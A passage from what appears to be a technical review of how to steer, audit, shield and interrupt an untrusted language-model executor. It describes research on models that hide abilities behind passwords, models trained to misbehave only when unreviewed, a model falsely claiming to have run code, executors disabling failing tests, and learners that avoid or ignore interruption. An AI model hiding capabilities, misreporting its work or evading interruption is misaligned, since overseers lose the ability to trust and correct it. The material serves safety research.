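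Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. This makes sense because reinforcement learning rewards the model's own attempts, so it can strengthen only behaviours the model sometimes produces, whereas distillation trains the model on a teacher's text, which may contain behaviours it never produces. The Llama model that Ward and colleagues could not get to backtrack is the base of the 8-billion-parameter pair, where steering also closed none of the gap.

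The same distinction applies to the persistent modes that Harrasse and colleagues found. Three of their four reasoning models were distilled from R1, so some of those modes may be new behaviours that no signal could have called up before distillation.

The conclusion is less secure for the lowest and highest figures. The low figures for distilled models could partly reflect poor vectors, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. The high figures come mainly from small models with little to gain. On the two sets of competition problems, steering recovered nearly all of the roughly 10 points that reinforcement learning had added to the smallest model, but only half to three-fifths of the 30 to 35 points it had added to the largest. The rest of the largest model's gain came from something other than a dozen vectors and a timing signal.

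Both the choice of vector and its timing mattered. In tests on two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the full hybrid closed about 77% of the gap. Picking a random category at the right moments closed 20% to 28%. Steering at random moments closed 28% for the 32-billion-parameter model and made the 1.5-billion-parameter model slightly worse than no steering.

### Thirteen numbers

The hybrid needs a new signal every few tokens. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, instead measured how much a single permanent change can do. Their method, TinyLoRA, corrects each weight matrix W as follows:

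W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the two strongest directions in W, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which many weight matrices can share. The model has 196 of these weight matrices, so with 13 numbers in total, about 15 matrices share each number.

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, although the paper's abstract says 8 billion. Training those 13 numbers (26 bytes, at two bytes each) with reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. Training on written solutions instead raised it to only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

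Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a reward is a sparse but clean signal. Right-or-wrong grades on four attempts carry at most four bits, all about success. A written solution carries far more information, most of it irrelevant, and a tiny update is too small to store the irrelevant part. This explanation fits the contrast between reinforcement learning and distillation. However, both studies rely heavily on Qwen2.5 models and mathematics, so they are not fully independent.

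The headline gain probably overstates what the 26 bytes added. In a second experiment with a different training setup, the untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers raised this to 91.8%. Part of the 15-point gain in the first experiment may therefore come from things like answer format. The harder tests in the second experiment are more convincing. Average accuracy across six tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning, so the 13 numbers achieved about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

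Nobody knows exactly what the numbers changed. Morris and colleagues theorize that the knowledge was already in the model and only the style had to change, for example towards longer answers. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models for the same performance. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer numbers, which is encouraging for directing a very large executor with a small signal.

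Finding a small signal can still take many graded attempts. Each training run made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of about 90,000. The billing company has far fewer repairs with known correct answers.

### Telling an old ability from a new one

Before relying on a small signal, the company would want to know whether the executor has the ability. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell, because a model may fail a test when it lacks either the skill or the right cue.

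*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap takes thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, which is still a tiny fraction of a large model's parameters.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn the idea into a measure. A model's loss on an example is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer using the model's predictions. If ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the trained model's average loss on new examples, then over n examples

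excess description length = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

Adding up how far a model's loss on each training example exceeds its final loss gives a rough measure of how much useful information it absorbed from the examples. Suppose two models start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, at a loss of 1 bit each, and both have a loss of 0.1 after 1,000 examples. If the first model's loss stayed at 1 for five examples and then dropped to 0.1, it absorbed 5 × 0.9, or 4.5 bits. If the second model's loss fell steadily over all 1,000, it absorbed about 450 bits. The first model probably already had the ability and needed a cue, while the second had to learn it.

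*Bits That Count* applies the measure to real models and finds the same pattern. Bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, and sometimes one example is enough. The company could fine-tune a copy of its executor on a few dozen repairs and see how quickly the loss falls. If it falls slowly, that would suggest that the executor needs training and that no menu entry will help.

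A failed attempt to bring out an ability proves less than a successful one. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) trained models to hide abilities unless given a password. Steering did not recover the hidden abilities, and on a coding task only fine-tuning did. An untrusted executor that hides an ability could look much like one that lacks it.

### What a prompt can make a fixed model do

Steering vectors and weight changes require access to the executor's internals. A controller that picks "draft a change" will more often send text, which has less influence on the behaviour of a fixed model.

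Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, analysed prefixes, which are trained vectors placed before the text at every layer. Any prompt in words has an equivalent prefix, so whatever a prefix cannot do, a prompt cannot do either. An attention head outputs a weighted average of information from the tokens it can see. If a prefix of one vector takes a share a of the attention, the output becomes

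new output = (1 − a) × old output + a × fixed vector

Suppose an attention head gives three words weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A prefix that takes half the attention reduces them to 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The first word still gets twice as much attention as the second, and no prefix can change that ratio.

Petrov and colleagues showed the effect with a small transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, but a prefix could not, because the attention head still attended to the smallest numbers first. A prefix could select a task from pretraining or combine skills learned there. Fine-tuning could teach a new task with the same number of trained parameters as a prefix that failed, so where a signal acts matters as well as its size. The 13 numbers act on the weights, so there may be no prompt that has the same effect.

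The formula is exact only for a single layer, because a prefix changes that layer's output, which can alter the attention in later layers. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes a later proof that, with suitable prefixes, a transformer needs only one attention head to approximate any continuous function. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that even a random, untrained attention layer can approximate a very wide class of functions when prompted with the right vectors.

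An untrained layer has no abilities to call up, so the prompt itself has to contain the function, which requires a longer prompt and larger vectors. A prompt that produces a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the model already had that behaviour, though a very short prompt is much better evidence.

Prompts made of ordinary text are more restricted than prompts made of freely chosen vectors. With a vocabulary of three words, there are 27 ways to assign a one-word answer to each one-word question, but a one-word prompt can select at most three of them. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that no fixed transformer can solve every possible task with text prompts of reasonable length, and that a prompt much shorter than the task will seldom enable a model to solve a task it fails without one.

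Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain the limit in terms of probability. A pretrained model behaves roughly as if it assigned probabilities to a range of possible tasks, and a prompt is evidence about which one it faces. Suppose an ideal predictor has been trained only on flips of coins that each have a fixed bias. A prompt with 70% heads will make it predict heads about 70% of the time. But no prompt will make it predict strict alternation, because it has learned to use only the number of heads and tails, and changing that requires changing its weights.

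Selecting among existing abilities is enough when pretraining covered that kind of task, as it almost certainly did for repairing a date function. It may not have covered a rule that only the billing company uses, in which case the company would have to explain the rule in the prompt or train the executor on it.

### Whether a small model could send the signal

None of these experiments had a small, separate model supply the signal. We can infer little from the size of a signal about how capable its sender has to be. For example, a yes or no to an operation is one bit, but it takes a surgeon to give a reliable answer.

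In the hybrid, the sender is a reasoning model as large as the base model, and it runs at every token. It does more than pick a category, because its disagreements with the base model mark where a better reasoner would have written something else. The signal is small, at most about half a bit per token when the hybrid steers 6% of tokens with ten categories, but the sender has to process the whole solution to produce it. The sender also began as a copy of the base model, so a company that distrusts the base model has little reason to trust the sender.

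The 13 numbers are the same for every token and every problem, so nothing has to send them while the model runs. The large model still determines what to do at each step. In terms of options, this is like choosing one behaviour at the start and letting it run to the end. The result supports the idea that a rare, coarse choice can make a large difference, but provides no evidence about when to switch between behaviours.

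The closest evidence on timing comes from MetaCtrl and from Kobayashi and colleagues. MetaCtrl uses a small controller to decide when a larger model should cut its reasoning short. Kobayashi and colleagues' small policy relies on information from the larger network's activations, which would be risky if that network were untrusted. Venhoff and colleagues cite related work by Cheng and colleagues, who trained lightweight probes in 2025 to decide when to steer. Those probes would carry the same risk if they read an untrusted model's activations.

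A fairly simple direct test would be to train a small model to predict, from the text alone, when the reasoning model would intervene and which category it would pick. The hybrid would then use those predictions. If it still closed about 76% of the gap, a weak model could supply the timing. If the share fell to 20% or 30%, the small model would be no better than the random choices in the earlier tests.

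The billing controller's task is easier in one respect, because it chooses only once every few dozen steps and gets a test result before the most important choice. It might therefore succeed even if a small model failed the token-level test.

### Other signals of the same size

If 26 bytes can bring out an ability, signals other than the controller's may do so too. Thirteen tokens of text, from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry at most about 26 bytes, and the executor reads thousands of tokens of complaints, code and test output. Text cannot do everything that a weight change can, but some of what the executor reads may still cue a behaviour the controller did not choose.

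There are probably many such cues. The experiments used random selections of 10 to 100 parameters, so the effect does not seem to depend on one special place in the network. The company also cannot expect to find every cue. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether some text prompt of reasonable length would make a given transformer solve a given task is NP-complete. Checking one proposed prompt is easy, but no known method can quickly rule out all of them for every model.

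Finetuning a small share of a model's parameters can also reveal hidden behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the output. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten standard prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from honest controls. The team then trained 5% of each model's parameters on open examples of the bad behaviour. In all five cases, the model with the hidden behaviour showed more of it than its control did.

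The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it had not run. Training 5% of the parameters in an add-on to the model brought out 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of the add-on's parameters. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found.

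Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with other audits under realistic conditions, and 5% of a large model's parameters is far more than 13. But the billing company could try it on a copy of its executor, using examples in which a model disables a failing test or claims to have run tests that it skipped. The company would first have to think of the behaviour, because the method needs examples of it.

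## Judging a behaviour before it starts and stopping it midway

Auditing a copy of the executor happens before live work begins. Once a real complaint arrives, the controller's side can still try to prevent harm by refusing to start a behaviour that looks dangerous in the current state, or by stopping one that is going wrong.

### Shields

A shield is a component that checks each choice before it takes effect and blocks, replaces or down-weights the unsafe ones. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed the idea for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). The designer supplies a simplified model of the environment and writes safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "never publish before the tests have passed". An algorithm then builds the shield from both.

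The shield needs only the learner's inputs and outputs, so it works the same way however complicated the learner is. This makes it attractive for an untrusted model. In the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned better. The main drawback is that somebody has to know, at least roughly, which actions are unsafe in which states. The billing company knows this for "publish" but has a much vaguer idea for "draft a change".

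Later shields work with probabilities. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives a strict safety guarantee for both training and use, if the designer knows the safety-relevant dynamics of the environment. Probabilistic logic shields, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, do not require that knowledge. A short logic program takes the current state s and a possible action a, and computes safe(s, a), the probability that the action obeys the rules. However, the program normally evaluates safety only one step ahead.

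### Why one step is not enough

Ascari and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light. This is safe while the light is green, but if it turns red, the car may be going too fast to stop. Similarly, the executor might start converting the invoice database to a new format and find halfway through that some records do not fit it. Every step up to that point was harmless, but now both stopping and carrying on will do damage.

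Small risks also add up. If each step of a 60-step draft is safe with probability 0.99, and the risks are independent, the whole draft is safe with probability 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. A shield that blocks any step whose probability of being safe is below 0.95 would allow all 60 steps.

The logic program could look further ahead, but someone would have to describe how the environment responds to each action, and the computation would grow sharply with every extra step.

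### The safety of a whole option

Probabilistic Option Shielding, which Ascari and colleagues published in November 2026, rates whole options. Suppose an option starts in state s and runs for T steps, with action a₀ in state s₀, a₁ in s₁ and so on. Its safety is the expected product of the safeties of its steps:

safe(s, o) = E[ safe(s₀, a₀) × safe(s₁, a₁) × … × safe(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁) ]

The expectation E averages over all the ways the run could go, including how long it lasts. If an option always takes three steps with safeties of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.98, its overall safety is about 0.92.

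The same quantity can be written one step at a time, using the termination condition β:

safe(s, o) = E[ safe(s, a) · ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · safe(s′, o) ) ]

The safety of the first step is multiplied by the safety of the remaining steps, unless the option ends in the next state s′. In the example, the last step has a safety of 0.98, the last two have 0.95 × 0.98, or 0.931, and all three have 0.99 × 0.931, which is again 0.92. If the option had a 20% chance of ending after its first step, the result would be 0.99 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.931), or about 0.94.

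The unknown quantity appears on both sides of this equation, so a unique solution isn't guaranteed. Ascari and colleagues prove that there is exactly one if no run can last longer than some fixed number of steps, N. Applying the right-hand side at most N times to any initial guess between 0 and 1 for each state gives the solution. The proof compares two guesses and shows that, after k applications, they differ by at most the probability that the option is still running after k steps. That probability is zero after N steps, so all guesses lead to the same answer.

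The theorem limits an option's length because the equation can otherwise have more than one solution. If an option never ends and all its steps are safe, the equation holds for safe(s, o) = 1, but also for 0.3. A 1 in 60 chance of ending at every step, the substitute for a step limit mentioned earlier, does not meet the theorem's condition because a run can still have any length. The argument then works only in a weaker form. The difference between two guesses shrinks by a factor of 59/60 each time the equation is applied, so the guesses only approach the answer gradually.

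### Learning the estimate

Calculating the expectation requires the probability of each next state, which nobody knows for a language model editing code. Ascari and colleagues therefore learn an estimate from experience, which they call a safety critic. After each step inside an option, the critic computes a target y and moves its estimate part of the way there:

y = safe(s, a) · [ β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · estimate(s′, o) ]

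estimate(s, o) ← estimate(s, o) + α [ y − estimate(s, o) ]

Suppose the critic rates "draft a change" at 0.80 in the current state. The next step has a safety of 0.99, the draft continues, and the critic rates the new state at 0.90. The target is 0.99 × 0.90, or 0.891. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the estimate rises from 0.80 to about 0.81.

An option's true safety depends on the option and its environment, but not on how often the controller picks it, so the critic can learn it in advance from runs under a different controller. The billing company could train the critic on records from a period when its staff chose the behaviours.

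### Why reweighting is not a veto

The shield multiplies the controller's probability for each option, μ(o | s), by the option's safety, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

μ⁺(o | s) = safe(s, o) · μ(o | s) / Σₒ′ safe(s, o′) · μ(o′ | s)

Suppose the controller gives two options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and their safeties (the chance that each finishes safely) are 0.5 and 0.95. Multiplying each probability by the option's safety gives 0.35 and 0.285, which rescale to about 0.55 and 0.45. The option that goes wrong half the time is still the more likely choice. This reweighting raises the chance that the chosen option finishes safely from 0.64 to 0.70, whereas vetoing every option with a safety below 0.9 would raise it to 0.95.

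Only the ratio between the safeties matters. Safeties of 0.05 and 0.095 would produce the same 0.55 and 0.45, so the shield still picks an option when every option is dangerous. Adding "call a person", with a safety of 1, helps only if the controller already gives it some probability. If the controller gives it 1% and gives 99% to an option with a safety of 0.05, the shield raises the chance of a call to only 17%.

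A controller that learns with the shield in place can also compensate for it. In the first example, raising its preference for the risky option from 0.70 to 0.82 would bring the final probability back to 0.70. Training favours this whenever the risky option earns more reward. A company that wants a firm limit should therefore add a threshold and a default for when no option passes, such as calling a person.

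### The tests in LogiCity

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. Each of its four options took it to the next junction in one direction. Half of the episodes took place at school time, when pedestrians stood on the shortest route.

The larger map had 43 by 43 cells and a military zone that was always forbidden, so the safe route needed a long detour. On the smaller map, which had 23 by 23 cells, the agent had to repeat its previous movement with probability 0.3 at each step, so turning away from pedestrians at the last moment could fail.

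There were five baselines, all trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

- single actions with no protection;
- single actions with a one-step probabilistic logic shield;
- options with no protection;
- options with a fixed penalty for each violation;
- options with a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty during training to keep violations under a limit.

Each method had ten runs of 500,000 steps. The table shows how much option shielding reduced violations compared with baselines that also learned to reach the goal.

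| Map | Baseline | Critic learned during the run | Critic trained beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | options, no protection | 87% fewer | almost no violations |
| Larger | options, Lagrangian | 83% fewer | almost no violations |
| Smaller | options, fixed penalty | 79% fewer | 99% fewer |
| Smaller | options, Lagrangian | 80% fewer | 99% fewer |
| Smaller | single actions, one-step shield | 75% fewer | 98% fewer |

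On the larger map, the agent with the one-step shield also had few violations, but it never learned to reach the goal, so its low count means little. Fixed penalties failed there too, as agents in the tuning runs earned no reward with any of the six penalty sizes. The smaller map gives the fairest comparison between judging one step and judging a whole option because both agents succeeded there, although one agent chose single actions and the other chose options.

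The percentages don't show how many violations remained. The Lagrangian baseline had about 770 violations in its tuning runs on the larger map, so an 83% reduction would leave roughly 130. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a company that can't tolerate 130 bad releases would need to train the critic first, on experience it can gather safely.

Two features of the tests also made shielding easier. A violation ended the episode without a reward, so the agent never had to trade safety for reward. The sensors were perfect, so each step was either certainly safe or certainly unsafe. An option that was bound to hit a pedestrian had a safety of 0, so multiplying by it vetoed the option. For billing software, most safety estimates would fall between 0 and 1.

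### What the estimate takes for granted

The rules have to be right, because the critic extends the one-step rules over time but cannot add to them. If no rule covers deleting a failing test, the critic will rate a draft that deletes one as perfectly safe. Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors. In the billing case, trusted code could reliably detect a command that touches the customer database, but not a harmful edit to a date function.

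Multiplying the safeties of the steps also assumes that, for a given sequence of states and actions, the risks are independent. The assumption makes little difference for short options. With steps of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.98, the true safety is between 0.92 and 0.95, however the risks are related. With 60 steps of 0.99, it could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.99. If the 1% risk at each step comes from a single misunderstanding of the complaint, the draft's safety is far higher than the product, 0.55. LogiCity did not test the assumption, because its steps had no intermediate risks to multiply.

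Finally, the ratings, like the controller's forecasts, depend on each option's behaviour staying the same. If an untrusted executor does something else under the same name, a rating of 0.92 no longer applies to what it is doing.

### Penalising surprise

A different approach changes the options themselves. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, train options to avoid unpredictable results. They use the temporal-difference error δ, the gap between the value the system expected from a step and the reward and new value it got. The options then maximise

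Q(s₀, o₀) − ψ · E[δ²]

Here s₀ and o₀ are the state and option at the start of an episode, and ψ sets how much the system dislikes surprises.

In a world of four rooms, reaching the goal earned 50 and ordinary cells earned 0. A patch of slippery "frozen" cells gave random rewards between −15 and 15. These average 0, so an agent that looks only at expected reward has no reason to avoid the patch. A reward drawn evenly from that range has a variance of 75, so the penalty is 3.75 when ψ is 0.05. Agents with this penalty learned to go round the patch, while agents without it took the shortest route through the patch.

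The results on Atari games were mixed. With ψ at 0.10, the average score rose from 2,285 to 2,711 in Ms. Pac-Man and from 761 to 925 in Amidar. In Q\*bert, the best setting scored 17,642 compared with 16,881, which is well within the variation between games. Setting ψ to 0.25 reduced the Q\*bert score to 298.

The larger problem for containment is that the penalty is for surprise, and harmful behaviour can be predictable. A behaviour that deletes the audit log every time incurs no penalty. The penalty also works by training the options, so it relies on the untrusted model to learn caution. It doesn't affect the rule for ending an option, because Jain and colleagues make each option responsible for its own safety while it runs.

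### Checks that keep a way out

In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, De Cooman and Suykens (2025) check a simulated car's manoeuvres both before they start and while they run. The car has options such as "change to the left lane" and "speed up by 2 metres per second". At every step, a manoeuvre that looks unsafe from the current state can't start, and if it is already running, it ends. An emergency option, which brakes as hard as the safety limits allow, is always available.

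The check is based on stopping distances. Suppose both cars can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the front car is travelling at 25 metres per second and the rear car at 30. The front car needs 62.5 metres to stop and the rear car needs 90, so the gap between them shrinks by 27.5 metres. If the gap starts at 40 metres, 12.5 metres remain, and the rule compares this with a minimum distance.

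The check looks only at present positions and speeds, but because it tests whether a safe stop is still possible, it deals with delayed harm that a simple one-step shield misses. The billing company could similarly require that the last working version can still be restored after every step. Trusted code can check that a backup exists and loads correctly without analysing the draft. The rule would not cover irreversible actions, such as sending wrong invoices to customers.

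Jamgochian, Buehrle and colleagues (2022), in *SHAIL*, use one safety prediction both to judge options before they start and to stop them midway. They use it to reweight the options as Ascari and colleagues do, and a running option ends with probability 1 minus its predicted safety. They trained a policy to imitate human drivers at a busy roundabout, using recorded traffic. The policy got through without a collision in 77.7% of episodes, compared with 53.0% without the safety layer and early endings. With vehicles from a recording it had not trained on, the figures were 64.4% and 39.9%.

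A collision in more than a fifth of episodes is still a poor result, and the predictor was crude, assuming that other vehicles would keep their present speed. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefits of choosing well and stopping early. However, a policy without options reached 68.3%, better than the version with options and no safety layer, so committing to a behaviour with no way to end it was apparently worse than having no long behaviours.

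These designs need a default action that is safe in the state where the shield uses it. The shield in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) simulates each proposed action one step ahead and replaces it with doing nothing if it would overload a line. Doing nothing can be dangerous when a grid is already overloading. After a forced line failure on a small grid, an ordinary policy lasted 50 steps on average, and the same kind of policy with a shield lasted 158. But the shielded policy's average peak load was still 1.14 times a line's limit, although the shield was supposed to keep loads below the limit.

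A hierarchical policy with the shield survived all 200 steps with a peak of 0.85 and almost no vetoes. The advantage disappeared on a much larger grid, where the ordinary policy also survived all 200 steps and peaked at 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the hierarchical policy. Malik leaves overloads that build up over several steps to future work.

### When to interrupt

Stopping a behaviour can increase reward as well as safety. In *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Singh and colleagues describe a situation much like the billing company's, where someone already has controllers for parts of a task and must decide how to switch between them. The 1999 paper on options contains the full theorem.

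While option o is running, the controller compares Q(s, o), the value of letting it continue, with V(s), the value of choosing again with its usual policy. It interrupts whenever Q(s, o) is lower. Sutton and colleagues prove that this never lowers the value of any state, and raises the value of every state from which an interruption might occur. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the controller allows interruptions during one option only, and then returns to its old policy. Until an interruption occurs, nothing changes.
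2. If one occurs in state s, the old policy would have earned Q(s, o) from there, while the new one earns V(s), which is higher. Allowing interruptions during that option therefore loses nothing.
3. The same is true of the next option, and of the one after that. Extending the change one option at a time never lowers the value, and in the limit the controller allows interruptions throughout.

If the corridor robot described earlier has "halt" on its menu, this rule stops its walk in the middle cell, where continuing is worth 0 and halting is worth 1. Stopping there recovers the full 0.90.

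In an example from the paper, a traveller crosses a plane using seven options, each of which leads to a landmark. The trip takes 600 steps if the traveller goes all the way to each landmark. Interrupting an option as soon as another is worth more cuts the corners and shortens the trip to 474 steps. The best possible route takes 425, so interruption removes 126 of the 175 extra steps without new options or further learning.

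The comparison itself is cheap, but the controller has to make it at every step. In the billing case, that means looking at the state 52 times instead of three. It also needs values for states in the middle of an option, which the learning rule described earlier does not supply, because it updates only the state in which an option started. De Cooman and Suykens use a method called intra-option learning, which updates the value after every step:

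Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γ · U(s′, o) − Q(s, o) ]

U(s′, o) is the value of continuing with o if o does not end in s′, and the value of the best available option if it does.

### When the values are wrong

The theorem assumes the controller has the true values of its policy, but a small model has only estimates. Suppose each estimate can be wrong by up to 0.05. For example, continuing a draft might have a true value of 0.60 but an estimate of 0.55, while redrafting has a true value of 0.51 but an estimate of 0.56. The controller would then switch to redrafting and lose 0.09 in true value.

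If no estimate is wrong by more than e, a mistaken switch can lose up to 2e. The controller can avoid such mistakes by switching only when the alternative looks better by more than 2e. The theorem still holds if the controller passes up some opportunities to interrupt. But e is hard to know, especially when the estimates depend on an account of the work that the executor helped to write.

Frequent checks also create more chances for error. If each check has an independent 2% chance of causing a mistaken switch, a 37-step draft checked at every step has a 53% chance of being wrongly cut short, and a controller that keeps starting again may never finish one.

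### The price of switching

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, make switching expensive. They start with a constrained problem, which is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the total cost of switching low. Solving that directly takes too much computation and does not suit learning from experience, so they subtract a deliberation cost from the reward each time the controller switches. When the option-critic adjusts an option's termination condition, it then uses

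Q(s, o) − V(s) + η

instead of Q(s, o) − V(s), where η is the cost. In the earlier example, an option worth 0.78 became more likely to end because choosing again was worth 0.80. With η at 0.02, the two sides balance. The cost therefore acts as the margin that a controller with uncertain values needs, and setting it to 2e would prevent mistaken switches.

A fixed switching penalty, η, can lead the controller to continue a behaviour that has become less safe. If a broken release has a reward of −20 and a good one has a reward of 1, raising the chance of a broken release by 0.4 percentage points reduces the expected value by about 0.08. With η at 0.10, the controller would let the behaviour continue because this loss is smaller than the penalty. It would make sense to apply the penalty to switches between ordinary behaviours but not when the shield stops one.

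*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed cost with one that the system learns for each state and option. This is closer to what the billing company needs, since the company loses almost nothing by stopping the executor while it reads code, but stopping a release halfway may leave customers on different versions.

In theory, the value of choosing again already accounts for half-finished work, but in practice a controller that has seen few interruptions has little experience of the states they create, and it may have no suitable option for them. "Run the tests", for example, is useless on half a draft. If one of De Cooman and Suykens's lane changes ends early and leaves the car between two lanes, the same options can take it to the centre of either lane, provided that the move looks safe and the car is still travelling at 3 metres per second or more. The billing menu would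 need something similar, such as "discard the draft and restore the last version". "Publish" is harder to undo, so it would be better to prepare the release completely and then switch customers over in a single step that can't be stopped halfway.

### Learning from being stopped

People may also want to stop the system themselves, and a controller that is still learning could learn the wrong lesson from being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person switches the robot off and carries it inside, and it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would still rather have it fetch boxes. Similarly, if people often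 halted a controller's attempts to publish, it could learn to avoid publishing or to publish when nobody was watching.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own policy instead of an event in its environment. Like an option, an interruption has a rule for when it may start and a policy to follow while it lasts. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it comes to prefer the choices that would be best with no further interruptions.

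Q-learning has this property. Suppose the best choice in the next state is worth 0.8, but half the time a person forces a choice worth 0.2. Q-learning always updates with the best available value, 0.8. Sarsa, a closely related method, updates with the value of whichever choice actually follows, so it learns an average of 0.5 and starts to avoid that state. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change corrects this. When a person interrupts, Sarsa should update with the value of the choice it would have made itself.

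The guarantee holds only if the learner ignores some stop commands at random early in training, because it might never explore some states if every command worked from the beginning. In one schedule, the proportion ignored after t steps is c divided by the natural logarithm of t. After a million steps, the learner still ignores about 7% of commands with c = 1 and about 0.7% with c = 0.1. Ignoring stop commands is tolerable in a simulator but hardly on a live billing system, so the company would have to do this part of the training on a copy.

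The result applies mainly to the controller, because the executor in this design is frozen and learns nothing from being stopped unless its developer later trains it on records of the interrupted runs. The result also does not cover every controller. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can be made safely interruptible, and ToolOrchestra trained its controller with GRPO, which is one of these methods.

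A permanent restriction should be treated in the opposite way to an occasional stop. If the shield never allows "publish" in a certain state, the controller should learn that the state is worth less. De Cooman and Suykens therefore use only the available options when they calculate the best next value, because including the forbidden ones leads to worse policies. The company would have to record whether each stop came from a standing rule or from a person stepping in, and train on the two kinds differently.

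A system that ignores future interruptions also doesn't prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong point out that if a system shuts down every night at two o'clock, it should bring its work to a safe state beforehand, and that achieving this may need a completely different solution. A controller that learned to ignore future interruptions might start a release a minute before the shutdown.

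## Enforcing the choice in the weights and in the surrounding code

Safety estimates and interruptions help the controller decide what should run, but the decision has no effect unless the executor follows it. Many controllers send their choice only as text, as MetaCtrl does with "stop think", which doesn't force the model to follow it.

In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) compares such instructions with a reference monitor, the part of a secure computer system that checks every attempt to use a resource. A reference monitor must be tamper-proof, run every time and be small enough for people to verify completely. An instruction to a language model meets none of these requirements. Later text can override it, the model may not attend to it, and nobody can verify how billions of parameters will respond to it. Having the model check its own compliance doesn't solve this,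 because each check is another instruction to the same model.

### Monitor, allocator and enforcer

*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) divides the control of a deployed model into three parts. The monitor collects signals about a request, such as its content or who sent it. The allocator uses those signals to choose a setting, and the enforcer applies the setting while the model runs. In the billing design, the controller is the allocator, and the monitor is whatever reports the state of the work. The allocator can choose only among settings that the enforcer can impose, so even a perfect controller restricts nothing if its enforcer is an instruction in the prompt.

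An enforcer can be a gate inside the model, which makes some of the model's computation unavailable, or a filter outside it, which leaves the computation intact and withholds the output. Rauba and colleagues argue that filters are weak against repeated attempts. If a forbidden answer gets past a filter once in 500 attempts, someone who tries 1,000 times has an 86% chance of getting it. Repeated attempts don't help against a filter that never misses, such as code that rejects every release command during a draft, but few kinds of harm are as easy to recognise as a release command.

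### Withdrawing part of a model

Least privilege is a principle of computer security that gives each request only the access it needs. Rauba and colleagues apply it to language models by defining privilege as the computation a model can reach while it processes a request. To control this, they rewrite a weight matrix as a product of two smaller matrices, W ≈ BA, which is the same as a sum of simple components:

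W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g·a_g

Each b is a column of B, each a is a row of A, and g is the privilege level, or rank. Lowering g removes terms from the end of the sum, so at a higher rank the model can still compute everything it could at a lower one.

Suppose a matrix has two components, and each writes to a different one of two output numbers. An input that gives (7, 2) at rank 2 gives (7, 0) at rank 1, because the second component has been removed. The second number is then 0 for every input, so a prompt can't change it, since a prompt affects only what goes into the matrix.

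Removing components from an ordinary pretrained model ruins it, because training prepared the model to work only at full rank. Rauba and colleagues therefore train it further:

1. They factor the chosen matrices by singular value decomposition, a standard method that puts the largest components first.
2. At each training step, they run the model on the same text at full rank and at one lower rank, which they pick at random.
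3. They adjust the factors to reduce both prediction losses, L_full and L_g, through the combined loss

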